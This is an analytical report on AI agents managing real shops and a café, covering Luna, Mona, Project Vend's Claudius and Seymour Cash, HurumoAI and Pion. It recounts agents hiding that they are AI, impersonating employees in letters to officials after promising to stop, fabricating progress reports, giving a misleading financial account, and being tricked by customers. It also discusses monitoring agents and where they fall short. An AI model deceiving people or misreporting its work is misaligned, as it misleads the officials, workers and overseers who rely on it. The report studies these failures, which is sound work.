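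Luna found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and posted a review of their work, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article. It then advertised for shop workers and interviewed applicants by phone and video. When one applicant remarked that Luna's camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. But daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* reports that Luna didn't mention being an AI when it judged that saying so would make hiring harder. Luna hired three people.

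Luna filled the shop with candles, board games, honey, granola bars and a random selection of books, including four copies of one about mushrooms. It ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. It designed a smiley-face logo for mugs and hoodies, but some of the faces printed as plain circles.

The prices were high even for the neighbourhood. A mug cost $28 and a hoodie $75. Luna charged $48 for Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, which normally sells for $25, according to etailment, a German retail news site. The founders had left off price tags to make customers talk to Luna, so people had to pick up a telephone and ask what things cost. When SFGate's reporter tried to buy an Olipop soda, Luna answered that the shop didn't sell lollipops, according to a passage quoted on Slashdot.

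### The shop's accounts

By late April, Andon Market had lost $13,000. Luna said the store could turn a profit in three months, but the founders thought that was unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

Luna estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day in sales to break even. That looks too low if the estimate was meant to include rent, which is roughly $250 a day. Andon Market's website lists opening hours that total 56 a week, so one worker at $22 an hour, the lower of Luna's two pay rates, would cost an average of $176 a day. That would leave about $74 a day to buy the goods the shop sold for $500, before paying for the model.

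After five months the shop's revenue was about $20,000, etailment reports. That is some $130 a day, far below $500. Just over $60,000 of the budget was left. Running the model had cost the shop about $20,000, about as much as its revenue.

The remaining balance makes the business look healthier than it was. Even if all the sales revenue went back into the account, only about $60,000 had been spent from it. Five months' rent and one worker's wages would come to around $64,000 before buying any stock, so Andon Labs must have paid some costs separately. Felix Johnson, who worked in the shop, said the rent and operating costs were covered for three years and that "We're not pushing sales", according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

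Thirteen days after opening, Luna acknowledged in a post called *On Running a Real Business* that curiosity about AI would bring people in once but wouldn't sustain the store through a three-year lease. To give people a reason to return, it had arranged to sell local artists' work and started a book club. In September a reporter from the magazine IEEE Spectrum talked to Felix about an hour into his shift. Two customers had come in, and both had taken free pins and stickers and left without buying anything.

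### Andon Café

Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini, opened its café in Stockholm's Vasastan district on 18 April, according to Business Today (2026). Andon Labs had told it to make a profit, be friendly, work out the details itself and ask for any tools it lacked. Mona read the lease and drew up a list of tasks that included registering the food business, finding suppliers and hiring staff.

Mona couldn't use BankID, the digital identity system that Swedes use to sign contracts and deal with the authorities, so it chose companies that didn't ask for it. Mona signed a three-year electricity contract with the energy company Vattenfall without comparing prices, according to tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*, a Croatian report. People at Andon Labs had to handle tasks that required BankID, such as registering the business and filing tax returns.

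Mona handled recruitment fairly well. It turned down applicants with doctorates and engineering careers because they had too little experience with coffee, which seems sensible. But it invited candidates to in-person interviews at the café, which it couldn't attend, before switching to phone interviews. It hired two baristas.

Mona's first problems were with the daily orders. In the first week it bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes how the baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame". AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026) reports that Mona also bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000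 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits. On some days Mona bought too much bread, and on others it missed the ordering deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

### From a busy opening to ten purchases a day

Reports of the café's finances in its first weeks seem to conflict, mainly because they measure different things. AP reported sales of more than $5,700 since the opening and less than $5,000 left from a budget of over $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, subtracted the remaining budget from the original and wrote that Mona had spent over $16,000. If the sales revenue went into the same account, spending was closer to $22,000. The social media account Sensemaker reported sales of 44,000 kronor (between $4,500 and $5,000) for the first two weeks, which fits AP's slightly later total.

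AP reported that much of the café's spending was on one-time set-up costs. Landymore blamed the shrinking budget on needless supplies, but AP's explanation is more plausible, since napkins and gloves are cheap and a new café has to buy a lot before it can serve anyone.

The café did badly in November, and set-up costs can't explain it. Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that on most days that month the café had fewer than ten purchases, and on many of them the cost of running the model matched or exceeded the day's revenue. The 44,000 kronor from the opening weeks works out at about 3,100 a day. Ten purchases of 100 kronor each would have brought in less than a third of that.

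Gemini may no longer have been the manager by then. In July Sensemaker warned against drawing the lesson "Gemini bad, GPT good" from the café, which suggests a comparison with an OpenAI model but doesn't establish that Andon Labs switched. The drop in sales therefore can't be attributed to either model.

### Why the agents kept making the same mistakes

Hanna Petersson, of Andon Labs' technical staff, thinks Mona ordered too much because of its limited context window. Once the record of an old order drops out of the window, "she completely forgets what she has ordered in the past", Landymore quotes Petersson as saying. Suppose Mona orders 500 gloves and a barista mentions gloves in a message two weeks later. If the first order is no longer in the window and Mona doesn't look it up, it may well order another 500. Six such orders would total 3,000 gloves, but a single careless order could also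 be that large.

Forgetting probably explains the repeat orders, and record-keeping software like that in Anthropic's office shop should prevent most of them. But Mona bought eggs because it lacked information about the kitchen, which better records of past orders wouldn't have supplied. Agents know a building only through text and photographs. Luna repeatedly saw an electrical cover in photographs of the shop floor, mistook it for a loose coaster and asked a worker to remove it.

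The agents were also slow to correct their mistakes. Luna kept ordering candles when the shop already had too many, and it mixed up the staff schedule so badly that the shop closed for three days. The slow correction is partly because a shop with few sales provides little information. Andon Market had sales of $130 a day, equivalent to four or five mugs, spread over many products. It could take weeks to learn that one kind of candle doesn't sell, and by then the earlier sales might no longer be in the agent's context window. By contrast, a simulated vending machine gives an agent a year of sales figures in a few hours.

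Because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the café's fresh sandwiches. Canned tomatoes last longer, but few people want them in a sandwich, so the change was likely to reduce sales.

An invented example shows why a café should accept some waste. A sandwich costs 20 kronor to make and sells for 60. Each day 6, 8 or 10 customers want one, with equal probability, and the café throws away whatever is left.

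| Sandwiches made each day | Average thrown away | Average daily profit, kronor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 240 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 280 |
| 10 | 2 | 280 |

A manager who refuses to throw anything away earns 40 kronor a day less than one who makes eight. If avoiding waste were the only goal, the manager could simply make none. AutoVend's stock-control program is designed to avoid the error of considering only waste.

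### Luna as an employer

Luna wrote an employee handbook that promised a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and possible dismissal for continued lateness. One worker then came late to 17 of 23 shifts. On one shift, when nobody else was working, the shop opened 68 minutes late. Luna recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals, TechFeed reports. The worker also bought snacks with the company card and left the shop floor without permission.

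According to Andon Labs, the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory, but Luna found it once the company told it to search. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Andon Labs also asked Luna to consider whether the employee was the right fit. Luna then decided to fire the employee, and a person carried out the dismissal. Andon Labs believes this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee.

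HRKatha (2026), a human-resources news site, reported that the worker had received repeated warnings and extra training over several months. That is hard to reconcile with the eleven late arrivals Luna ignored, unless HRKatha counted informal reminders as warnings. etailment mentions 27 late arrivals without a warning, a figure that may cover the whole staff.

Petersson said a human manager would have fired the worker much earlier. That is probably true, but the leniency can't have cost the shop much, because sales averaged about $16 an hour and opening 68 minutes late would lose less than $20. A colleague told Pirate Wires (2026) that this was the easiest job he had ever had and called his boss "a damn near non-entity". He was more worried that Luna wasn't making money. Felix described Luna as a "decent manager" who was flexible about time off, but he sometimes ignored its instructions because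 he didn't want to leave the shop floor unattended.

Luna had access to the security cameras. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, lists harms including Luna's monitoring of staff, its false statements and its attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law. In Stockholm, Mona often messaged the baristas outside working hours, which Swedish employers are not supposed to do.

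Luna also paid Johnson $24 an hour and the two women it hired $22, and offered no health benefits. *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (Barmann, 2026) raised the pay gap as an ethical problem. Luna said it paid Johnson more because he had more experience. He had worked in retail for a long time, and three people are too few to show a bias. But Luna gave this reason when a journalist asked, and a language model can produce a plausible justification for almost any decision. A record of its reasoning from when it set the wages would be better evidence.

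### Costs for people outside the experiment

Unlike the staff, the officials who dealt with Mona had not agreed to work with an AI. Mona applied to the Swedish police for an outdoor seating permit and included a sketch of the street, which it had never seen. The police returned the application for corrections, and Mona eventually got the permit.

When Mona applied for an alcohol licence, it wrote to the authorities in the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would take a real person more seriously. After Andon Labs objected, Mona promised to stop, but soon sent another message in a different employee's name. This matters because officials need to know who is responsible for an application. The repetition also suggests that an agent's promise offers little protection if the agent can still send the same kind of email.

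Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics* summarizes Willison's objection that the café was wasting the time of suppliers and police. One faulty application takes an official perhaps an hour, but thousands of agents filing such applications would be a burden. Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked AP who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. For now the obvious answer is Andon Labs, which owns the café and employs the staff. Blame will be harder to assign if companies sell agents like Mona to owners who barely supervise them.

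### How much of the loss to blame on the agents

New shops often lose money in their first months, as Barmann acknowledges about Andon Market. If half of all new shops run by people were losing money at this stage, two of them picked at random would both be losing money one time in four, so two losses are weak evidence that the AI managers were unusually bad.

The founders also made some of the decisions that hurt sales. They chose the San Francisco premises and agreed to the rent before Luna had any say. They also removed the price tags, so a customer has to make a phone call before buying a bar of soap. A human manager would probably have lost sales without price tags too.

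But both businesses had advantages that most new shops lack. Andon Market was on the front page of The New York Times, and many wealthy people walk past it. A shop with that much free publicity should sell more than $130 worth of goods a day. Luna chose the stock and charged almost twice the normal price for a book, so it deserves much of the blame for visitors leaving without buying anything.

It is harder to judge how far Mona was to blame. Missed bread orders may have driven away some regular customers, but the café also lost its novelty, and outdoor seating is much less useful in November than in May. With fewer than ten purchases on most days, even perfect ordering wouldn't have made the café profitable. It needed many more customers, and Mona had not found a way to attract them in almost seven months.

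## AI bosses, AI subordinates and specialist agents

Luna and Mona both repeated mistakes, although each had other agents working under it. Developers use several agents mainly for supervision and division of labour. A supervising agent directs or checks another, which should catch bad decisions such as a discount that a customer has talked an AI shopkeeper into. Dividing the labour gives each agent its own job, tools and memory, which should stop it from losing track of one task while it works on another. Anthropic and Andon Labs tried both in the second phase of Project Vend, when they gave the shopkeeper Claudius a boss and a colleague.

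### Seymour Cash

The boss was a chief executive agent named Seymour Cash. It gave Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel for the two agents. Anthropic hoped the pressure would stop Claudius from giving discounts and free goods.

In one message, Cash praised Claudius for taking $408.75 that day, banned profit margins below 50% and required its own approval for every financial decision. Cash, whose job was to watch the numbers, also made a small error. It wrote that the shop had earned $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000 and needed another $12,287.25, but the correct figure is $12,350.80.

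After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the shop gave away half as many items, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused over a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. A refund costs the shop the full price and a discount only part of it, so the shop could have ended up worse off. The amounts in this example are invented, but the changes in the numbers of concessions match Anthropic's.

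| Weekly concessions | Before Cash | After Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts, $1 each | 50, costing $50 | 10, costing $10 |
| Free items, $2 each | 10, costing $20 | 5, costing $10 |
| Refunds, $6 each | 5, costing $30 | 15, costing $90 |
| Store credits, $6 each | 5, costing $30 | 10, costing $60 |
| Total | $130 | $170 |

Anthropic doesn't give the amounts, so Cash may have saved money overall. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted the counts for the number of orders. The shop was growing, and tripling the orders would about triple the refunds under the same policy. Some of the customers who got refunds were probably owed the money.

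Cash may not have caused the fall in discounts, since Anthropic also improved Claudius's instructions and customers grew tired of asking for them. Anthropic suspects that the shop started making money despite having Cash as its chief executive. That is plausible, but nobody ran the same shop with and without Cash to test it.

### Why a copy makes a poor supervisor

Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks this is why they shared many blind spots. Suppose customers trick Claudius into 20 bad deals, and Cash reviews them all. If Cash wrongly approves one deal in five, and its mistakes are unrelated to Claudius's, four bad deals go through. If the same arguments fool both agents, all 20 go through, even though the owner paid for a second agent to review them.

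The onion contract shows the problem well. Cash should have questioned the deal, but it drafted the illegal terms itself.

Shared blind spots don't explain every failure. In the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, Claudius correctly suspected that the board minutes were forged, but the chief executive agent accepted them. Adding a supervisor made the outcome worse because the chief executive had authority over Claudius.

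A copy of the same model could still be a useful check if it received different information. A reviewer given only the cost and the proposed price, not the customer's plea, would have less reason to be generous. Ordinary software could reject any price below cost. Anthropic's compulsory price checks helped more than Cash did and led the company to conclude that "bureaucracy matters".

Andon Labs also uses agents that monitor the shopkeepers without giving them orders. Its *Safety Report* (2025) describes oversight agents that look for obvious misconduct and report it to staff as it happens. To save money, they read only short, overlapping stretches of messages, so they often can't tell whether a shopkeeper is telling the truth. A reasoning model later searches longer stretches of the record, which gives it more context, but it may find a bad deal only after the shop has made it.

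### Clothius

Clothius, an agent that worked alongside Claudius, designed and ordered T-shirts, hats, socks and other merchandise, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink. Clothius had tools for placing a customer's image on a product. Many of its products made a decent profit, and it even made money on some tungsten cubes.

Anthropic considers Clothius a more successful addition than Cash, partly because the two agents had clearly separate roles. That makes sense even if Clothius had the same weaknesses as Claudius, because a supervisor has to notice mistakes that its subordinate missed, whereas a merchandise designer only has to do its own job. The designer also doesn't need the snack shop's messages in its context window.

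But Clothius had other advantages. Anthropic's employees liked branded goods and had few other places to order them. The cubes became much easier to sell at a profit after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could add the lettering itself. Specialisation also didn't prevent bad prices, since the hats sold at a loss.

### How agents talk themselves into a crisis

Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that Cash and Claudius had been chatting all night. In one exchange, Cash announced "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" and claimed that the business had gone from nothing to $527 and an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents" in under 13 hours. The shop's machines were on two continents, in San Francisco, New York and London. Claudius called these reported results "the absolute pinnacle of achievement" and said that it had written 27 notes about the journey.

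The cause is probably a feedback loop in which each agent responds to the other's messages. If a model tends to answer an enthusiastic message with a slightly more enthusiastic one, two copies can keep escalating until something interrupts them. At night, there were no customers to bring the conversation back to snacks.

The loop can also occur with a single agent, because a model reads its own earlier output. In one of Andon Labs' deployments, customers wanted refunds, which staff had to process by hand. When the staff didn't answer for a while, the chief executive agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, began to write about an "EMPIRE NUCLEAR PAYMENT APOCALYPSE" and complained that nobody had responded for more than 30 minutes. It then filled its records with notes and tasks that had almost no practical meaning.

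Andon Labs found that agents wrote to one another more verbosely and less professionally than they wrote to customers. In extreme cases they became so convinced of an emergency that they stopped using their tools efficiently. Their excitement can also hide bad reasoning. When a customer suggested stocking gym membership cards, an operations agent claimed that they could bring in over $500 a month with "zero risk". The operations agent had only just started its research, but the chief executive repeated the claim and called it an "EMPIRE TRANSFORMATION" instead of asking, as a supervisor should, where the $500 figure came from.

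Anthropic eventually stopped most of Cash's late-night rambling with firmer instructions. A developer could also limit how many messages the agents exchange before a customer writes or buys something.

One of Andon Labs' deployments had two operations agents under a chief executive. Over several months, Andon Labs saw neither operations agent try to overrule or sidestep the chief executive's decisions. Agents talked of empires, but Andon Labs saw none try to seize power in a way that matched that talk. This is mildly reassuring, but the agents had little to disagree about. Cash approved most of what Claudius asked for, so Claudius had little reason to disobey. Agents with conflicting goals might behave differently.

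### When several agents beat one

None of the shops offers a fair comparison between one agent and several. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team, with the tools, instructions and computing budget held constant. It covers 260 combinations of model, task and design. The nine models include Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, both of which ran Claudius in the second phase.

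In a centralised team, a manager agent divides the task, checks the workers' results and combines them. In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree. A hybrid team has a manager but also lets workers talk to one another. In an independent team, the agents work alone, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. The table gives average success rates.

| Task | One agent | Team with a manager | Best team |
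|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% (centralised) |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% (decentralised) |
| Finding information online | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% (decentralised) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

The manager helped a great deal with financial analysis but halved the success rate in Minecraft. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the work can be split among agents. In the financial task, one agent could study company filings while another read the news and a third looked at operations. The manager then combined their findings.

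In Minecraft, making a diorite wall takes three steps: looking up the recipe, moving the diorite to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. The team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work. Messages between the agents used up computing budget that they needed for planning.

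Teams also tended to improve results little or make them worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This is a rough rule, and the office tasks are an exception. Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains 37% of the variation in results, though it correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the combinations held back for testing. The software and command-line tests used only 20 problems per combination, so their small differences may be due to chance.

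The study offers some support for supervision. Teams with a manager beat independent teams on five of the six tasks, though they clearly beat a single agent on only one. These success rates are better evidence than Kim and colleagues' error measure, by which errors multiplied 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in teams with a manager. That measure estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks on average, only 1.18 times the single-agent rate of 53.4%.

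Managers are also expensive. A centralised team needed almost four times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. In a shop with profits as thin as Claudius's, the extra tokens could cost more than the manager saves.

Running a shop involves both kinds of work. Several agents can research different products at the same time, and designing a hat is largely separate from ordering crisps. But each order changes the cash and storage space available for the next, so dividing ordering decisions among agents is riskier. This is consistent with Clothius getting better results than Cash, although none of the six tasks involved running a business for months.

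### Why teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of agent teams at work and found that teams often did little better than single agents on popular tests. The paper's later conference version covers more than 1,600 records from seven systems. From a close reading of 150 records, it identifies 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes and inadequate checking. For example, agents disobeyed the task's instructions, failed to ask for clarification or ignored what another agent had told them.

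Better design can reduce some of these problems. ChatDev, a team of agents that imitates a software company, completed 25.0% of its programming tasks at first. Cemri and colleagues raised that to 34.4% with one change and to 40.6% with another. People made those changes, so a team's better results don't necessarily mean that its agents have improved.

Checking fails when an agent assumes other agents have already done it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that estimated the probability of an event. The later agents didn't check whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence, and the chain produced a confident answer. In another case, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. These two cases don't show how often such failures happen, but the gym cards and the forged minutes went wrong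 in similar ways.

Agents that belong to different owners face further difficulties. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures that arise when agents have private information and serve different people. For instance, an agent may never discover that another agent can do what it needs. Claudius and Cash avoided that problem because they shared an operator, but a shop agent that buys from a supplier's agent might run into it.

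### Companies staffed by agents

TheAgentCompany, a test developed by Frank Xu and colleagues, simulates a small software company where an agent writes code, handles paperwork and asks simulated colleagues for information. The test mainly measures how well one agent does office work, because the simulated colleagues don't share the job. Kim and colleagues cite a completion rate of 30% without human help, but that figure comes from models that are now well out of date.

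Journalist Evan Ratliff went further in 2025 and founded HurumoAI, a start-up in which he was the only human. His five AI employees included Ash, the chief technology officer, and Megan, who led marketing. He gave them distinct personalities and let them communicate freely by email, Slack, text and phone. Ratliff told the story in his podcast *Shell Game*. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes the company as an experiment to find out what agents can and can't do.

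The agents designed a logo, built a website and eventually released their own AI service, according to Marketplace's *What happens when all your coworkers are AI?* (2025). Their main project was Sloth Surf, an app that procrastinates on the user's behalf. But they also fabricated progress reports and brainstormed company retreats in the wilderness, Newser reported.

An invented report can do lasting damage if it enters an agent's memory. If Ash tells Megan that user testing is finished when nobody has tested anything, both agents record the statement, and Megan starts planning the launch. The next time Ratliff asks about testing, both agents can confirm that it was done, but they are relying on the same false statement. An interview with Ratliff on the podcast Clearer Thinking covered how a growing memory log gives an agent a false history. It also covered the need for triggers, which start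 an agent working, and stop conditions, which end the work.

Ratliff still made the main decisions, according to Futurism's *AI From Accounting*. HurumoAI shows that one person can make a product with a team of agents, but it is poor evidence that the agents could have run the company without him.

### Pion

Andon Labs now offers this kind of arrangement to other companies. On Pion, the platform it announced on 14 September 2026, a supervisor agent called Andonos assigns work to other agents, tracks their progress and keeps them working in the direction the owner chose. According to *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес*, the owner can get updates from Andonos without talking to the other agents, but can also step in at any level. Fortune reported that Andon Labs' stores and cafés already used a similar structure, with a lead agent above sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages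 and logistics.

This saves the owner time but makes the owner depend on Andonos for information. If a sub-agent invents a progress report and Andonos passes it on, the owner may not find out without checking the sub-agent's work. Andon Labs says automated monitoring is its highest priority, and how well that monitoring works may matter more than how well Andonos gives orders.

Andon Labs used Pion internally for over a year, on its vending machines, Andon Market, the Stockholm café and its radio stations. *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises*, a French report on the launch, attributes the early losses of the store and the café to rent and wages, and reports that quality improved as newer models arrived. These results don't show whether Andonos helps, because they include no comparison with the same business run by a single agent.

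## The human work behind AI-run shops

Anthropic gave Claudius two AI colleagues, but wrote after the second phase that all three agents still needed "a great deal of human support". People delivered goods and stacked shelves. They also got the agents out of trouble with customers, and that kind of help makes an agent look more capable than it is.

The table sorts the human contribution to the vending, shop and café trials into six kinds.

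| Kind of help | Documented case | Would a capable human manager need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical labour | Andon Labs' staff restocked Claudius's shop | Yes, in most businesses |
| Money and legal standing | Andon Labs signed the lease for Luna's shop | Yes, if the manager is an employee |
| Approval of actions | A person had to check Claudius's purchases in the second phase | For large purchases |
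| Rescue from mistakes | Project Vend's overseers reversed a false election | Rarely |
| Prompting and redesign | Andon Labs told Luna to look for its own staff rules | Some training, but few reminders |
| Custom drawn by novelty | People visited Andon Market because an AI ran it | No, and a human manager wouldn't get it |

### Hands, money and signatures

In the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic didn't tell Claudius that Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shop, was also the shop's wholesaler. Claudius's email tool didn't send real emails, so the trial tested whether Claudius could choose and order goods, but not whether it could get a real supplier to answer, agree on a price and deliver on time.

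In the second phase, Anthropic employees in other offices helped keep the machines there stocked, and two more gave sales advice. Andon Labs also bought the laser etching machine.

Labour can easily cost more than a small shop earns. By August 2025 the seven machines in Andon Labs' wider network had taken in just over $14,000, or about $2,000 each. At $20 an hour, 100 hours of work would use up all of that, leaving nothing to pay for the goods.

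Andon Labs also supplied the legal standing that its agents lack. Andon Market belongs to a company called Vendings and Stuff, which Andon Labs owns, News Anyway reports. Claudius had earlier chosen the same name for its office shop. Andon Labs formally employs the workers in San Francisco and Stockholm, although Luna and Mona chose them. It also pays Anthropic for the model behind Luna, according to etailment. In Stockholm, Mona took over the lease and some starting capital only after the premises had been found, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*

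### Who could say no

In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay for goods, so that it would always check with a person before buying. Andon Labs had similar controls on its wider network. A person reviewed outgoing email and took the final step in every purchase, and staff handled refunds by hand.

Requiring human approval changes the result only when someone refuses. When impostors persuaded one of the vending agents to sell MacBooks for $5 each, the order still needed a person's approval. If a MacBook costs $1,000, selling fifteen at that price would have lost about as much money as all seven machines had taken in. Andon Labs says it will keep people in charge of high-stakes actions until it is certain that the models and its own controls can withstand such tricks.

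Controls can also make an agent perform worse. The chief executive agent began writing about a "nuclear" payment crisis while it was waiting for Andon Labs' staff to process refunds. It might not have written that way if it had had a working refund tool.

Accounts differ on how much human approval Luna needed. *On Running a Real Business*, a post by Luna, claims that in one week Luna ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, arranged to sell art and changed the staff schedule, all without prior approval. It also says Luna went to "the Board" when a checkout tool broke. SFGate's reporter wrote that humans had to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions. Luna wrote the post because readers of Hacker News, a technology forum, doubted its independence. One had asked for logs of human and AI decisions, but the post gives a description instead, which is weak evidence because a model may not have information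 about what people do behind its tools.

### Who caught the mistakes

The next table lists the main documented cases in which people stopped or corrected something an agent had done.

| Trial | What the agent did | Who caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Office shop | Agreed to an illegal onion contract | An Anthropic employee |
| Office shop | Offered a security job at $10 an hour | An Anthropic employee |
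| Office shop | Announced that an employee was now chief executive | The project's overseers |
| Vending network | Wrote to MIT about licensing algorithms | A human reviewer |
| Vending network | Agreed to sell MacBooks for $5 | Andon Labs, before the purchase |
| Vending network | Sold everything for $1 | Someone who asked about the finances, then Andon Labs |
| Andon Market | Let an employee come late for months | Andon Labs |
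| Andon Market | Overlooked labour law | Andon Labs, and sometimes the workers |
| Café | Bought eggs for a kitchen without a stove | The baristas |
| Café | Wrote to officials in employees' names | Andon Labs |

In several of these cases, a customer or shop worker noticed the problem. At Andon Market, workers sometimes had to watch for breaches of labour law themselves. An operator that recorded only its own interventions would miss this help.

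One agent sold a customer $50,000 in store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It asked Andon Labs for guidance only after someone questioned whether the sale was viable, and in its message it still called the $1,000 a "major cash injection". Anyone who relied on that message would have thought the business was in better shape than it was.

The goods in that sale would have cost about 35 times the whole network's total sales. The shop couldn't have lost that much, because by the agent's own account it had only about $1,001. It would have gone bankrupt and left its customers without their goods. The customers were also testing the agent, and people who expected to receive a Cybertruck for $1 might have behaved differently. Even so, the network's accounts would have looked much worse without the cancellations.

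None of the vending agents made a meaningful profit, even with regular human intervention. This intervention included reminders to make a profit, some of which came from well-meaning customers rather than Andon Labs.

### Changing the agent during the trial

When people redesign an AI-run shop, they affect its results for longer than when they step in to fix a single problem. Anthropic acknowledges that the two phases of Project Vend were not clearly separated, so the rising profits partly reflect what people had learned about running an AI shopkeeper.

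The model behind Luna changed more than once, and for at least part of July it was Fable 5. News reports disagree about which model Luna was running on when it decided to dismiss the employee. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes Luna as built on Sonnet 4.6, while Andon Labs' own announcement, reproduced in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, names Opus 4.8.

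### Who fired the worker at Andon Market

When Andon Labs had Luna search its memory for its attendance rules and review the late worker, Luna first recommended a formal warning, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts*. It recommended dismissing the worker only after Andon Labs asked it to think more carefully about whether the worker suited the job. Andon Labs' staff reviewed the recommendation. Pirate Wires reports that a person broke the news because Luna said a conversation would be the best way to do it.

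Luna's handbook required a formal written warning before any dismissal, so Luna's first answer may have followed the rules more closely than its second. That depends on whether the worker had already received one, and the accounts conflict.

Petersson said Andon Labs would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision, and that it let this firing stand because it was warranted. But the lab had already stepped in because Luna was too slow to act. It also chose when to ask Luna whether the worker should stay, and asked again after Luna gave a milder answer. A human manager whose employer asked that twice would probably conclude that the employer wanted the worker gone.

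Andon Labs acknowledged that "we had to remind her to act", according to The Star. The company still considers the dismissal informative because it hadn't been sure current models would make such a decision. It replayed the situation with seven models and says most would have done the same. If the replays included the lab's questions, they show what models recommend after a reminder but not whether they would act without one.

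A later case suggests that reminders were still needed. In July, a worker told Luna to expect a half-hour delay, then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna, by then running on Fable 5, recorded "no issue".

Short accounts of the dismissal often leave out the lab's part. The OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its incident register, states that the AI fired the worker and doesn't mention the reminder. The summary's full title also links the firing to the shop's financial losses, although Andon Market was already losing money in April.

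### Customers who came to see an AI

Barmann (2026) wrote in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that Andon Market had no clear purpose except as marketing for Andon Labs, and admitted that his article was adding to the publicity. Luna had accepted a milder version of this criticism in its own post.

Novelty may have raised sales at Andon Market, because curious visitors who buy a mug add revenue that Luna's choice of stock alone might not have earned. It may also have lowered profits in Anthropic's office shop, where it was part of the reason employees tricked Claudius. Counting new and returning customers separately would help show how much of a shop's trade depends on curiosity.

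### Help that any manager would need

Andon Labs' main reply is that its businesses have human workers but no human decision-makers. Petersson, quoted by NDTV, expects AIs to create a lot of economic value but to be "bottlenecked by physical labour". In a passage quoted by blooloop, an attractions-industry news site, the company says Luna used gig workers to build the shop and employees to run it because general-purpose robots aren't ready. This reply is sound for physical work, since the owner of an ordinary shop also hires painters and clerks.

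People carried boxes for the agents and also corrected their judgment, so the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim, in Lichtenberg's description of the original vending machine, that an agent could run a business "with no human input".

Andon Labs also says it protects its workers on purpose. "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," it wrote when the shop opened, though it expects such guarantees to become unworkable. The power to veto dismissals therefore doesn't show that Luna is a bad manager, any more than requiring human managers to consult the personnel department shows that they are incompetent. The veto limits Luna's authority from the start, but it corrects a failure by Luna only if someone has to use it.

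A useful test is whether a competent person with the same job, information and powers would have needed the same help. Claudius has no body, so it needed someone to fill the fridge, as would a human manager working from another city. But a competent manager wouldn't need to be told that $1 is too little for a Cybertruck, or that an employee who is late for most shifts is a problem.

Some cases are harder to sort. Many human shopkeepers would also have needed someone to tell them that the onion contract was illegal. Mona couldn't have run the café without people at Andon Labs because it couldn't use BankID, though that doesn't count against its business judgment.

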